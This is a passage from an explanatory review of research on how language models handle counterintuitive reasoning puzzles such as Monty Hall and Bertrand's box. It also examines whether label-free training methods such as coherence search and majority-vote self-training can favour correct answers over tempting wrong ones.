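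The fall supports the view that memory helps with famous puzzles, but its size is hard to interpret. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle despite the new story, so the fall may understate how much they relied on memory. But a new story can also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to memory, as it can for people. A longer story has more to keep track of, and an unusual setting can obscure which facts matter.

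### When the memorised answer is wrong

Altered versions avoid some of this difficulty, because a model that relies on memory will give the answer to the original puzzle, which is now wrong. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small changes. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, though proving it takes some thought. In the altered version there are 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon.

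Every model did worse on the trivial versions of the puzzles than on the originals. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.6 percent of the originals and 74.2 percent of the trivial versions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8 and 62.9 percent. On about a fifth of the trivial versions, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered incorrectly and gave a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

For 64 of the trivial puzzles, the researchers also wrote a version with a new story, such as football fans who change teams instead of chameleons that change colour. All nine models they tested did better with the new story, by 5 to 19 percentage points. The logic was the same, so the familiar wording must have made the puzzles harder for the models. But memory cannot explain all the failures, because even with the new story, o3 got a fifth of these puzzles wrong and the other models did worse.

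In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they tested eleven models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The strongest solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often repeating the standard solution to the original.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured memorisation directly in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles and wrote a version of each without the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, he simply rides out on Monday. Nine models, all without extended reasoning, solved 84.9 percent of the riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, solving 80.5 percent of them and 50.5 percent of the riddles.

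The researchers tested whether a model had memorised a riddle by giving it the first 40 percent of the text and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. Differences in difficulty between riddles would not produce this pattern, since a model should do better on both versions of an easier riddle. The pattern is the clearest evidence that a memorised solution can displace a simple inference.

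However, the riddles depend on wordplay rather than calculation, so they fall outside the class of problems considered here. Ending a question with "How is this possible?" also suggests that there is a trick. And one of the nine models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually answered correctly when the trick was gone. It got 91 percent of all the items right, so a model can have learned the famous riddles well without applying their solutions everywhere.

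A model that uses chain of thought can still answer the version of a puzzle it has memorized. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, each pair of rabbits keeps producing new pairs, and the task is to calculate how the population grows. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an altered version in which the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning answered that the population stays the same. A reasoning model rejected that reading as too trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual growth.

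*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) found less evidence of memory in a related task. It tested four models on 40 published findings about the effects of policies, some of them counterintuitive. In one experiment, fining parents who collected their children late from daycare made more of them late. The models answered that question correctly only 39 percent of the time, although the study is among the most cited in behavioural economics. Across all 40 findings, the number of citations had no detectable relation to accuracy. This is weak evidence against recall, because all the studies were prominent and the models' familiarity with them may not have varied much.

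The same study found that chain of thought helps less when the answer is surprising. On questions about the direction of an effect, chain of thought raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for findings that match common expectations and by 13.8 points for findings that contradict them. However, these findings are facts about the world that a model cannot derive from the question. Written reasoning has usually helped more on the reflection problems and probability puzzles, where the model can work out the answer from the question.

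### Monty Hall with a golden sheep

One problem in the set by Avena and colleagues separates recall, intuition and calculation. As in the usual Monty Hall problem, the host knows what is behind each of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide sheep. One sheep belongs to a billionaire who will pay a great deal to get it back, so the contestant wants this "golden" sheep instead of the car. The contestant can recognise it, but the host does not know that it is special.

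The contestant picks a door. The host opens another door that has a sheep behind it, choosing at random if both of the other doors do. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep. Should the contestant switch to the remaining door, stay, or not care?

Imagine 600 games in which the first door hides each of the three things equally often:

| First door hides | Games in which the host shows the ordinary sheep | Games in which the host shows the golden sheep |
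|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 | 100 |
| Golden sheep | 200 | 0 |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 | 200 |

If the first door hides the car, the host can show either sheep. If that door hides the golden sheep, the host has to show the ordinary one, because the only other option is the car. The host shows the ordinary sheep in 300 games, and the golden sheep is behind the first door in 200 of them. Staying therefore wins with probability 2/3.

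A model that recalls the famous answer will answer "switch". A model that follows the usual intuition will treat the two closed doors as equally good. Only calculation leads to "stay". The canonical version cannot distinguish recall from calculation, because both give "switch". Avena and colleagues report that several models gave the memorised answer to the golden-sheep problem.

Memory could also help a model solve this version of the Monty Hall problem. As in the original, the car is behind the other closed door with probability 2/3, but the contestant no longer wants the car and so should stay. Having memorized why switching works in the original could let a model solve the new problem in one step, but it would fail if it had memorized only the word "switch".

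A single question with three possible answers proves little about any one model, since guessing would be right a third of the time. Many people also stay with their first door in the original game because they trust their first choice, and that habit would give the correct answer here. Also asking for the probability of winning would help, because neither guessing nor a habit of staying is likely to produce 2/3.

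### Whether the models reason

Avena and colleagues conclude that current models are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners. Their results show that a model can fail on elementary probability while doing well on harder mathematics. The stronger conclusion is based on the gap between 0.96 and 0.59, and several differences between the two sets of problems could have contributed to that gap.

The standard exercises came from a published textbook, while the researchers had reworded the well-known counterintuitive problems to make them hard to recognise. Some of the gap between the two sets may therefore reflect how well the models knew the textbook.

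Another factor is the amount of calculation. In one of the 20 counterintuitive problems, Alice and Bob check 100 hidden coins in different orders, and the first to see two heads wins. The task is to find the ratio of their chances of winning, and the published solution splits the game into four cases and adds up the probabilities over all the rounds. Many people would probably guess that the players have equal chances, but a model could avoid that mistake and still get the sum wrong. Avena and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong, so their averages do not separate intuitive errors from slips in a long calculation.

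This also affects the average of 0.59, which combines configurations with and without chain of thought. Answering the coin problem without writing anything down is a very different task from working through the cases. The best score, 0.84, is a better guide to what the models could do, and it is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason. It is imprecise, though, because each of the 20 problems counts for 5 percentage points and some of the answer keys are open to dispute.

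Avena and colleagues are more cautious in their closing discussion and say the evidence does not show that the models lack mathematical ability. They call the models' abilities unstable because performance varies with the wording of a problem and with suggestions in the prompt. That description fits the results better than a claim that models can or cannot reason. The scores are for models from spring 2026, and newer ones have appeared since.

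### Newer models playing people

A later study covers some of these newer models, but it had them role-play as people. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) examines whether simulated participants could replace real ones in psychology experiments. The researchers gave each model a series of invented personas, including how reflective each person was, and asked it to answer as that person would. The questions came from two four-item reflection tests, one already published and one that the researchers had assembled.

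In the main experiment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly, even when its persona was supposed to be unreflective. Real people gave the intuitive answer to 41.1 percent of the new questions. A smaller comparison used 150 personas and found large differences between models:

| Model | Setting | Intuitive answers across both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Default | 36.2% |
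| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Minimal thinking | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Thinking on | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Thinking off | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | High reasoning effort | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Reasoning off | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High reasoning effort | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No reasoning | 0.0% |

Turning off the extra reasoning removed most of the errors in Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the errors came from a failure to reflect, this should have produced more of them. These models more likely used the extra reasoning to work out what an unreflective person would say. The table should therefore not be read as a ranking of how easily the models fall for a tempting answer.

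GPT-5.6 Sol's result is more informative. It gave no intuitive answers in 1,200 attempts, even though it answered without reasoning first and was told to play people who were often unreflective. So at least one recent model reaches the correct answer on short problems of this kind without extended reasoning. Memory of published answers is less likely to explain results on the new test, because 5 to 32 percent of the human participants had seen each of its questions before, compared with 41 to 75 percent for the published test. But the researchers note that the individual puzzles may circulate online, so they cannot rule out memory.

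The role-playing also shows that some models can reproduce the pattern of which questions tempt people. In the main experiment, the questions that drew intuitive errors most and least often in each test were the same for Claude Sonnet 5 as for people. One model can therefore produce both the correct answer and the common mistake, depending partly on the prompt.

### One-word verdicts from a base model

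Nearly all of these scores come from models that companies trained as assistants, often with extensive practice at written reasoning. In the label-free methods described earlier, a base model usually gives a one-word verdict, with no room to write out the algebra. It can work something out internally, but otherwise its verdict depends on memory and plausibility.

Researchers have begun to measure how much a model can work out internally, which is still an open question. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time without writing out its reasoning. A model might solve the potato and camera problems this way but have little chance with the 100 coins.

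The best evidence about base models is old. Hagendorff and Fabi tested BLOOM and LLaMA, two open models trained only to predict text, on the 150 reflection problems and 50 trick questions, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). BLOOM gave the intuitive answer 56 percent of the time and LLaMA 63 percent. Later base models are much more capable, and their training text contains more discussion of these puzzles. But OpenAI's models stopped making these errors at about the time the company began training them as chat assistants, so part of the improvement may have come from that training, which base models do not get.

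Another experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues bears on Internal Coherence Maximization, which depends on how well a model can predict one label from the others. They showed GPT-3-davinci-003 correctly solved problems of the same kind before each new one. Two examples raised its accuracy on the widget problems from 2 to 92 percent. On problems like the bat and ball, accuracy started at 0 and took 30 examples to reach about 78 percent. The model already followed the intuitive rule but had to learn the correct one. A search that begins with eight labels would have given it far fewer examples. The comparison is loose, because the model predicted prices rather than true-or-false labels, and it was neither a base model nor a recent one.

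Showing a model wrong answers can also mislead it. Avena and colleagues added a suggested wrong answer to each of their counterintuitive problems, and the models' scores fell by 11 percent on average. When the suggestion came with a mistaken argument written by another model, scores fell by 34 percent, and chain of thought did not clearly help. Label-free methods that feed a model's own labels back to it usually include no argument, so the 11 percent drop is the closer comparison.

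Memory could have the opposite effect if the test includes a famous puzzle. Suppose the bat-and-ball problem is one of a hundred shopping problems, and the model recognises it and confidently marks 5 cents as true. That label is an example of the correct rule, and it could make the search more likely to choose correct labels for the other ninety-nine. The method would then appear to have found the truth through coherence, although the training text had in effect supplied the first label. A researcher could check for this by rerunning the method without the famous puzzle to see whether the other labels change.

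## Whether logical consistency can rule out the intuitive answer

Suppose a researcher removes the famous puzzles from a test so that memorised solutions can't affect the result. If coherence leads to the correct answer, the intuitive labels should then be rejected because they are inconsistent in some way, but they may be fully consistent if prominence determines the answer instead. Which view is right depends on how the questions are connected.

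### Questions that stand alone

One claim about Bertrand's box might be that, after a gold coin is drawn, the other coin is gold with probability 2/3, and another that the probability is 1/2. As with the shopping problems, Wen and colleagues' rule that two different answers cannot both be true allows either the correct labelling (only 2/3 is true) or the intuitive one (only 1/2 is true). It also allows both claims to be labelled false, so a hundred unrelated questions of this kind have 3¹⁰⁰ permitted labellings.

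The rule is only meant to stop the search from giving every claim the same label. Without a consistency check, the search almost always did this on Alpaca but rarely on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues credit most of their success to mutual predictability, and suggest that it probably also enforces probabilistic consistencies that simple rules can't capture. If so, mutual predictability might count against a set of labels that breaks the laws of probability, even when no rule forbids it.

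### Bertrand's contradiction

A box is a match if its two coins are the same metal. Two of the three boxes match, so the probability that the chosen box is a match is 2/3 before anyone opens a drawer.

The intuitive answer gives a match a probability of 1/2 after a gold coin and, by the same reasoning, 1/2 after a silver one. By the law of total probability, the overall probability is the average over the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is:

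P(match) = P(gold) × P(match, given gold) + P(silver) × P(match, given silver) = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2

But the overall probability is 2/3. Bertrand made the same argument about the mixed box, whose probability would, under the intuitive answer, rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever metal appeared.

In *Bertrand's Boxes*, Downey objects that Bertrand was right for the wrong reason, because he wrote as if opening a drawer could never change the probability of the mixed box. Downey's counterexample has three drawers in each box. One box holds three gold coins, another three silver, and the mixed box two gold and one silver. Finding a gold coin now raises the probability of the mixed box from 1/3 to 2/5. This is consistent, because finding a silver coin lowers it to 1/4, and the weighted average (5/9 × 2/5 + 4/9 × 1/4) is still 1/3. The intuitive answer is inconsistent because it requires the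 probability to rise after every possible result, which no probability can do.

The probability cannot be 1/2 after gold, 1/2 after silver, and 2/3 overall, but the law of total probability does not determine which of these claims to give up. Someone who trusted the two intuitive answers of 1/2 could conclude that the overall probability was also 1/2.

Even rejecting just one intuitive claim would be consistent. If a match had probability 1/2 after gold, it would need a probability of 5/6 after silver to give 2/3 overall. Ruling this out requires the additional fact that gold and silver play the same role in the puzzle, so the two probabilities must be equal. Since they average 2/3, each must be 2/3. A researcher who builds this symmetry into the check and treats the overall figure as given has therefore already solved the puzzle for the model.

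The bat-and-ball problem is easier in this respect because the question gives the total and the difference as facts, and their conflict with 10 cents rules out that price for the ball. An arithmetic check would leave 5 cents as the only consistent price, but a program that could run that check could also solve the problem.

### Which claim gives way

A label-free method could choose between the claims about Bertrand's box by how confident the model is in each. Suppose a model gives probability *p* to each of the two intuitive claims and 0.95 to the overall figure of 2/3. Suppose also that the labels must respect the law of total probability and the symmetry between gold and silver, but are otherwise independent. As in the coherence score described earlier, a labelling's score is the sum of the logarithms of its labels' probabilities:

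- The correct labelling rejects both intuitive claims and keeps the overall figure, for a score of 2 ln(1 − *p*) + ln 0.95.
- The intuitive labelling keeps both intuitive claims and rejects the overall figure, for a score of 2 ln *p* + ln 0.05.

The correct labelling scores higher only if 2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) is less than ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19. This requires *p*/(1 − *p*) < √19 ≈ 4.36, so *p* must be below about 0.81.

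| *p* | Score of the correct labelling | Score of the intuitive labelling | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −3.27 | −3.44 | Correct |
| 0.85 | −3.85 | −3.32 | Intuitive |

This illustrative calculation uses invented probabilities, and a real model's confidence in one label would depend on the others. It still shows how a consistency check can overturn an intuitive answer to which the model assigns a fairly high probability. At *p* = 0.80, the model would mark both intuitive claims true if it judged them separately, but the link to the overall figure reverses both labels. At *p* = 0.85, the same link makes the model reject a true claim to which it had assigned a probability of 95 percent.

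Without the symmetry, the best labelling at *p* = 0.80 would reject one intuitive claim and keep the other, and would be four times as probable as the correct labelling (0.152 against 0.038).

Further claims that intuition gets right would help. One might be that about 200 of 300 such boxes match, and another that someone who bets on a match before opening a drawer will win two times in three. Neither can be true if both intuitive claims are. Further intuitive claims have the opposite effect, such as the claims that the box is the mixed one with probability 1/2 after gold and 1/2 after silver. If the model gives *p* to every intuitive claim and 0.95 to every claim that intuition gets right, the threshold moves as follows:

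| Intuitive claims | Linked claims that intuition gets right | The correct labelling wins if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.68 |

The additional claims mostly restate the original ones, so treating them as independent exaggerates their effect. But a method that adds up scores claim by claim could have the same flaw, and its result would then depend partly on how many claims of each kind the researcher wrote.

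### The same question in different words

Rewording a question also links claims, because both versions must have the same answer. In *Self-Harmony*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a training method on the idea that correct answers are more likely than wrong ones to stay the same when a question is reworded. They found that correct answers were significantly more consistent between the two versions in every model they tested.

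The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question several times, usually 16.
2. It rewrites the question, for instance as a story or a game, and answers the new version as many times.
3. For each answer, the method takes the share it received in each version, p₀ and p₁, and calculates their harmonic mean, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁).
4. It treats the answer with the highest harmonic mean as correct and trains the model towards it.

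The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. Suppose a wrong answer gets 65 percent of the attempts at the original question but only 10 percent after rewording, while the correct answer gets 35 percent both times. The wrong answer has more votes in total, but its harmonic mean is about 17 percent, compared with 35 percent for the correct one.

Wang and colleagues tested five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on six sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. Their method came first among the label-free methods in 28 of the 30 comparisons. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 60.5 to 91.6 percent, while training on majority votes reached 88.8 percent at its best. The harmonic mean itself seems to add little, because when they replaced it with a majority vote within each version, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell by only about one percentage point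 for both models they tried.

None of these questions were chosen for having a tempting wrong answer, and there is good reason to doubt that the method would work on questions that were. If the wrong answer in the example got 60 percent after rewording instead of 10, its harmonic mean would be about 62 percent, and the method would train the model towards the error. The theorem behind the method does not cover this case, because it applies only when no answer's two shares add up to more than 100 percent. Wang and colleagues say this condition excludes only trivial cases that majority voting can solve, but majority voting fails when the dominant answer is intuitive but wrong.

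The intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem survives rewording, as GPT-3-davinci-003's errors on new variants by Hagendorff and colleagues showed. A new story leaves the easy subtraction in place, but other kinds of rewording might remove it. Wang and colleagues use a prompt that includes the strategy of starting from the final result and working backward. For the bat and ball, this would mean adding up the proposed prices, which would expose the error. Stating probability problems in counts might also help, as it does for people.

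Wang and colleagues examined questions on which more than half of a model's attempts had agreed on a wrong answer. After training, the model was right on 77.7 percent of them with the harmonic mean and 76.8 percent with majority voting. But in a separate comparison without training, a majority of 32 attempts was already right on about 76 percent of these questions. So most of the errors can't have been stable, which makes this a weak test of a persistent intuition.

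Two other studies give mixed support to the idea that stable answers tend to be true. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on carefully checked paraphrases. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower across the different wordings than on the original, so correct answers were not fully stable. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, majority voting across the wordings changed accuracy by between −4.2 and +3.4 points. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70 to 85 percent of questions, and that the most stable models were often not very accurate.

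Rewording a problem can also change its correct answer. If a paraphrase of Bertrand's box says only that the chosen box contains at least one gold coin, 1/2 becomes correct, as in Falk's example of the friend who rules out the silver box. A model that missed this difference would count the correct 1/2 on the paraphrase as support for the mistaken 1/2 on the original. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet solve 200 problems before and after rewriting, and accuracy fell from 98 or 99 percent to 87 or 88 percent. They regard this as good agreement, but the drop means that the rewriting changed some problems or made them harder.

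### Whether models obey the laws of probability

Bertrand's contradiction can help a label-free method only if the model's own judgements are sensitive to it. Early evidence was discouraging. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models often broke the laws of probability, and in much the same ways as people. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one of the laws they used requires P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) to equal zero. The totals from GPT-4's judgements were systematically above or below zero.

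The most direct recent test concerns the same law as Bertrand's contradiction. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven models for an overall probability and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them may be careful or careless. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. It is 0.114 if the source is careful, which has probability 0.258, and 0.374 if it is careless. The parts must combine to give the whole:

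0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the totals implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9 points. The least consistent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had a gap equivalent to about 9 points for probabilities near 50 percent. When the problem stated every number and required a fairly direct calculation, all seven models were close to exact. Bertrand's box also states everything needed for the calculation, so these models would probably not contradict themselves on it.

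This is more encouraging for assistants than for label-free methods, because the models in Potash's test averaged between 400 and 16,900 tokens of written reasoning per answer, while a base model giving a one-word verdict writes none. The test items also weren't designed to have tempting wrong answers.

Potash also found that inconsistency is a useful warning, because larger gaps tended to go with larger errors for every model, and measuring a gap does not require the correct answers. But the gap does not show which answer is wrong. Among Gemini 3.8 Flash's most inconsistent answers, the total calculated from the parts was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 the figure was only 28 percent, so its direct answers were usually better. A method that always trusted the parts, or always trusted the whole, would therefore tend to improve one model's answers and make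 the other's worse.

In one item, a consistency check catches a tempting error. The item gave counts for 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, the share among the batteries that were charged slowly. That figure is misleading because most of the slowly charged batteries came from the line whose batteries did better with slow charging. The model's answers about each line were all correct and combined to give the right figure, 0.605. Bertrand's box is the reverse case, since intuition gets the overall figure right but the parts wrong.

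Larger models generally do better on such tests, though not on all of them. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models from five families revised their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a model judged each possible answer to a question separately, and the probabilities should have added up to 1. The average deviation fell from 0.25 in a 0.8-billion-parameter model to 0.04 in a 27-billion-parameter one. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that models often failed on negation and that some kinds of consistency got worse with size.

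Models also usually follow the rule behind the Linda problem, that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. The five models in *OptimismBench* (2026) broke it in at most 10 percent of the English items, and three of them never did.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers could also train a model to obey the laws of probability. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) treats a model's probabilities as prices for bets and penalises the model whenever a trader could construct a Dutch book, a combination of bets that guarantees the trader a profit.

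Dragonevskiy proves that learning to predict text can produce this kind of inconsistency. Suppose half the writers in a text collection say the ball costs 10 cents and half deny it, and the two groups tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly might then give the 10-cent claim a probability of 0.8 in a casual style and 0.2 in a textbook style. A trader could sell a bet on the claim at 0.8, buy the same bet at 0.2 and keep 0.6 whatever the ball costs. More data would not close the gap, because the different probabilities correctly predict what people write in each style. Training the model to give the same probability in both styles would close it, but agreement on 0.8 would remove the trader's guaranteed profit just as well as agreement on 0.2.

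In experiments on small models, the training cut the guaranteed profit from bets on statements and their negations by a factor of about 100. But in half the runs, the model's probabilities collapsed and carried no useful information. As in contrast-consistent search, a constant answer of 0.5 is consistent but useless. Adding a calibration term, which rewards probabilities that match how often statements are true, prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy on the task. A model with 7 billion parameters became almost perfectly consistent, but it was also almost totally confident on most items, so Dragonevskiy regards part of that consistency as degenerate. Dragonevskiy also describes coherence as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

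Moving an incoherent set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set reduces the total squared error whatever the truth turns out to be, which gives a mathematical argument that consistency always helps accuracy. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to the ball costing 10 cents and 0.4 to it costing 5 cents. These add up to more than 1, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.75 and 0.25. If the ball costs 5 cents, the correction reduces the squared error from 1.17 to 1.125, and if it costs 10 cents, from 0.17 to 0.125. But the model still gives 10 cents three times the probability of 5 cents.

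## Whether agreement among samples and models favours the correct answer

A researcher can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer, instead of checking answers against the laws of probability. A language model picks each piece of text partly at random, so its attempts can end in different answers. Researchers hope that correct attempts will agree while wrong ones differ from one another. The method is usually called a majority vote, even when the most common answer gets less than half the votes. The answers can come from one model or several.

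A vote returns the most common answer, so it puts the prominence view into practice. Whether it solves a counterintuitive problem depends on how often the model reaches the correct answer and whether its wrong attempts give the same answer.

### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority deserves trust. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently picks the correct one with probability p. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability:

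p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so three voters do slightly better than one. Condorcet's theorem says that if p is above 1/2, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as more voters join. If p is below 1/2, the same arithmetic works in reverse, and the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong:

| Number of votes | Majority is right if p = 0.6 | Majority is right if p = 0.3 |
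|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% |
| 25 | 85% | 2% |
| 101 | 98% | Under 0.01% |

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give general bounds on how often a majority vote among a model's own samples is wrong. Let p be the probability that a single sample is correct. If p is at least 1/2 + γ, the majority of m samples is wrong with a probability of at most e^(−2mγ²). If p is at most 1/2 − γ, it is wrong with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²). More samples therefore reduce the effect of chance but cannot correct a model that is usually wrong on the problem. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone which case applies, because a wrong majority can be just as large as a correct one.

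With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the vote if the wrong answers are scattered. An answer with 30 percent beats seven others with 10 percent each. Counterintuitive problems remove this advantage, because most of the wrong votes go to one answer. In a vote among Stieger and Reips's volunteers, the correct answer would still win on the widget and lily pad questions, since just over half of them solved each one. On the bat and ball question, the wrong answer of 10 cents would win with 68 percent, against 28 percent for the correct answer.

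### Training a model on its own majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a training method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing their answers:

1. The model writes many responses to a question, 64 in the main experiments.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
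4. Training makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model starts again.

The method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. On MATH-500, a broader set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent, close to the result of training on the correct answers to the same problems. The method can also do better than the majority vote it starts from. In one experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, single answers after training were over 20 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote of 16 answers before training.

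Some of the improvement may come from shorter responses rather than a better ability to find correct answers. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller model's responses shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 600. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may have lost many points because its responses were cut off. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

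The method works on AIME even though the vote there was usually wrong. At the start of training, 37 percent of the labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain this as a "lucky hit". When the model gives many different wrong answers, most of them don't match a wrong label, so they correctly receive no reward. The most common answer made up only 16.6 percent of the untrained model's responses, so few wrong answers could earn a reward by mistake.

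The bat-and-ball problem allows very few lucky hits. Suppose a model's answers split as the volunteers' did, so that out of 100 responses, 68 say 10 cents, 28 say 5 cents and 4 give another answer or none. The label is then 10 cents, so the method wrongly rewards 68 responses and wrongly withholds the reward from 28. It is right only about the other 4, which get no reward. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) identify this kind of concentrated error as the main way that training on majority votes fails.

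Lucky hits can also become rarer during training, as the model's answers converge. *TRUER* (2026) describes an audit of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 in which rewards for wrong answers made up 82 percent of reward errors by the last stage of training. It also reports that a model's 32 samples often included a correct answer when the vote chose a wrong one.

### How a wrong majority grows

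He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derived a formula for how one round of training changes the model. If the most common answer has probability p, a complete update would raise it to:

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The parameter β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous behaviour. With β = 1, an update divides the odds of an unrewarded answer by e, or about 2.72.

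Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.40 and the intuitive answer with probability 0.60. The odds of the correct answer are then 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. They fall to about 0.25 after one update and 0.09 after a second, which correspond to probabilities of 0.20 and 0.08. If the correct answer had started at 0.60, the same two updates would have raised its probability to 0.80 and then 0.92. A modest difference at the start therefore determines whether the model moves towards the correct answer or away from it.

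In practice, each training step moves the model only part of the way toward always giving its most common answer. He et al. trained a model separately on each of four MATH-500 problems, taking 1,024 samples at every step. For each problem, the answer that was most common at the start rose from between 7 and 15 percent of the samples to at least 98.5 percent after 50 steps.

A related experiment shows that this process rarely changes which answer the model favours. The researchers trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether right or wrong. In the other three its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

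On larger sets of problems, training on majority votes tends to raise accuracy at first and then lower it. On about 17,000 mathematics problems, it initially worked as well as training on correct answers. Accuracy later fell while the rewards kept rising, because the model was learning to give matching answers, whether or not they were correct. A study by He and colleagues tried many settings and five kinds of self-generated reward, and performance eventually declined in nearly all cases. Even the most stable settings lasted only about 1,000 training steps.

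Training on only 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. In one test, the model improved on other problems even though almost all the majority answers to its 32 training problems were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally.

A test of a hundred shopping problems would fall within this safe range, but only in the sense that the model would keep its general ability. It could still become certain of a wrong price on every training problem. The mistakes would also be more closely related than usual, because they all follow the same rule, "subtract and stop". Rewarding that rule on sixty problems could plausibly lead the model to use it on the other forty, including any that it used to solve.

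### Correct answers that appear and then vanish

A model's average score can rise while it gets worse at many individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem as three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters were trained. Overall, the models already solved 44.5 percent of the problems reliably and continued to do so. They learned to solve only 0.7 percent that they had almost never solved before, and got substantially worse at 21.6 percent.

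Lin and colleagues also tracked when the correct answer disappeared on the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up failing. Early in training, the correct answer still won the vote about 58 percent of the time, but by the final third of training it almost never did. Once a wrong answer had taken over, the correct one rarely returned. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window.

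The comparison between 21.6 and 0.7 percent exaggerates the harm because the two categories have different thresholds. A problem counts as learned only if the model's accuracy on it began below 15 percent and finished at 50 percent or more, so a rise from 20 to 90 percent is excluded. The results for Llama are also hard to reconcile. Accuracy reportedly became much worse on 54 percent of MATH-500 problems and stayed reliably high on under 3 percent, yet the trained model's overall accuracy is given as 52.1 percent, up from 43.9. The share of MATH-500 problems on which accuracy became much worse was much smaller for the stronger models, at 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B.

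### Protecting the minority answer

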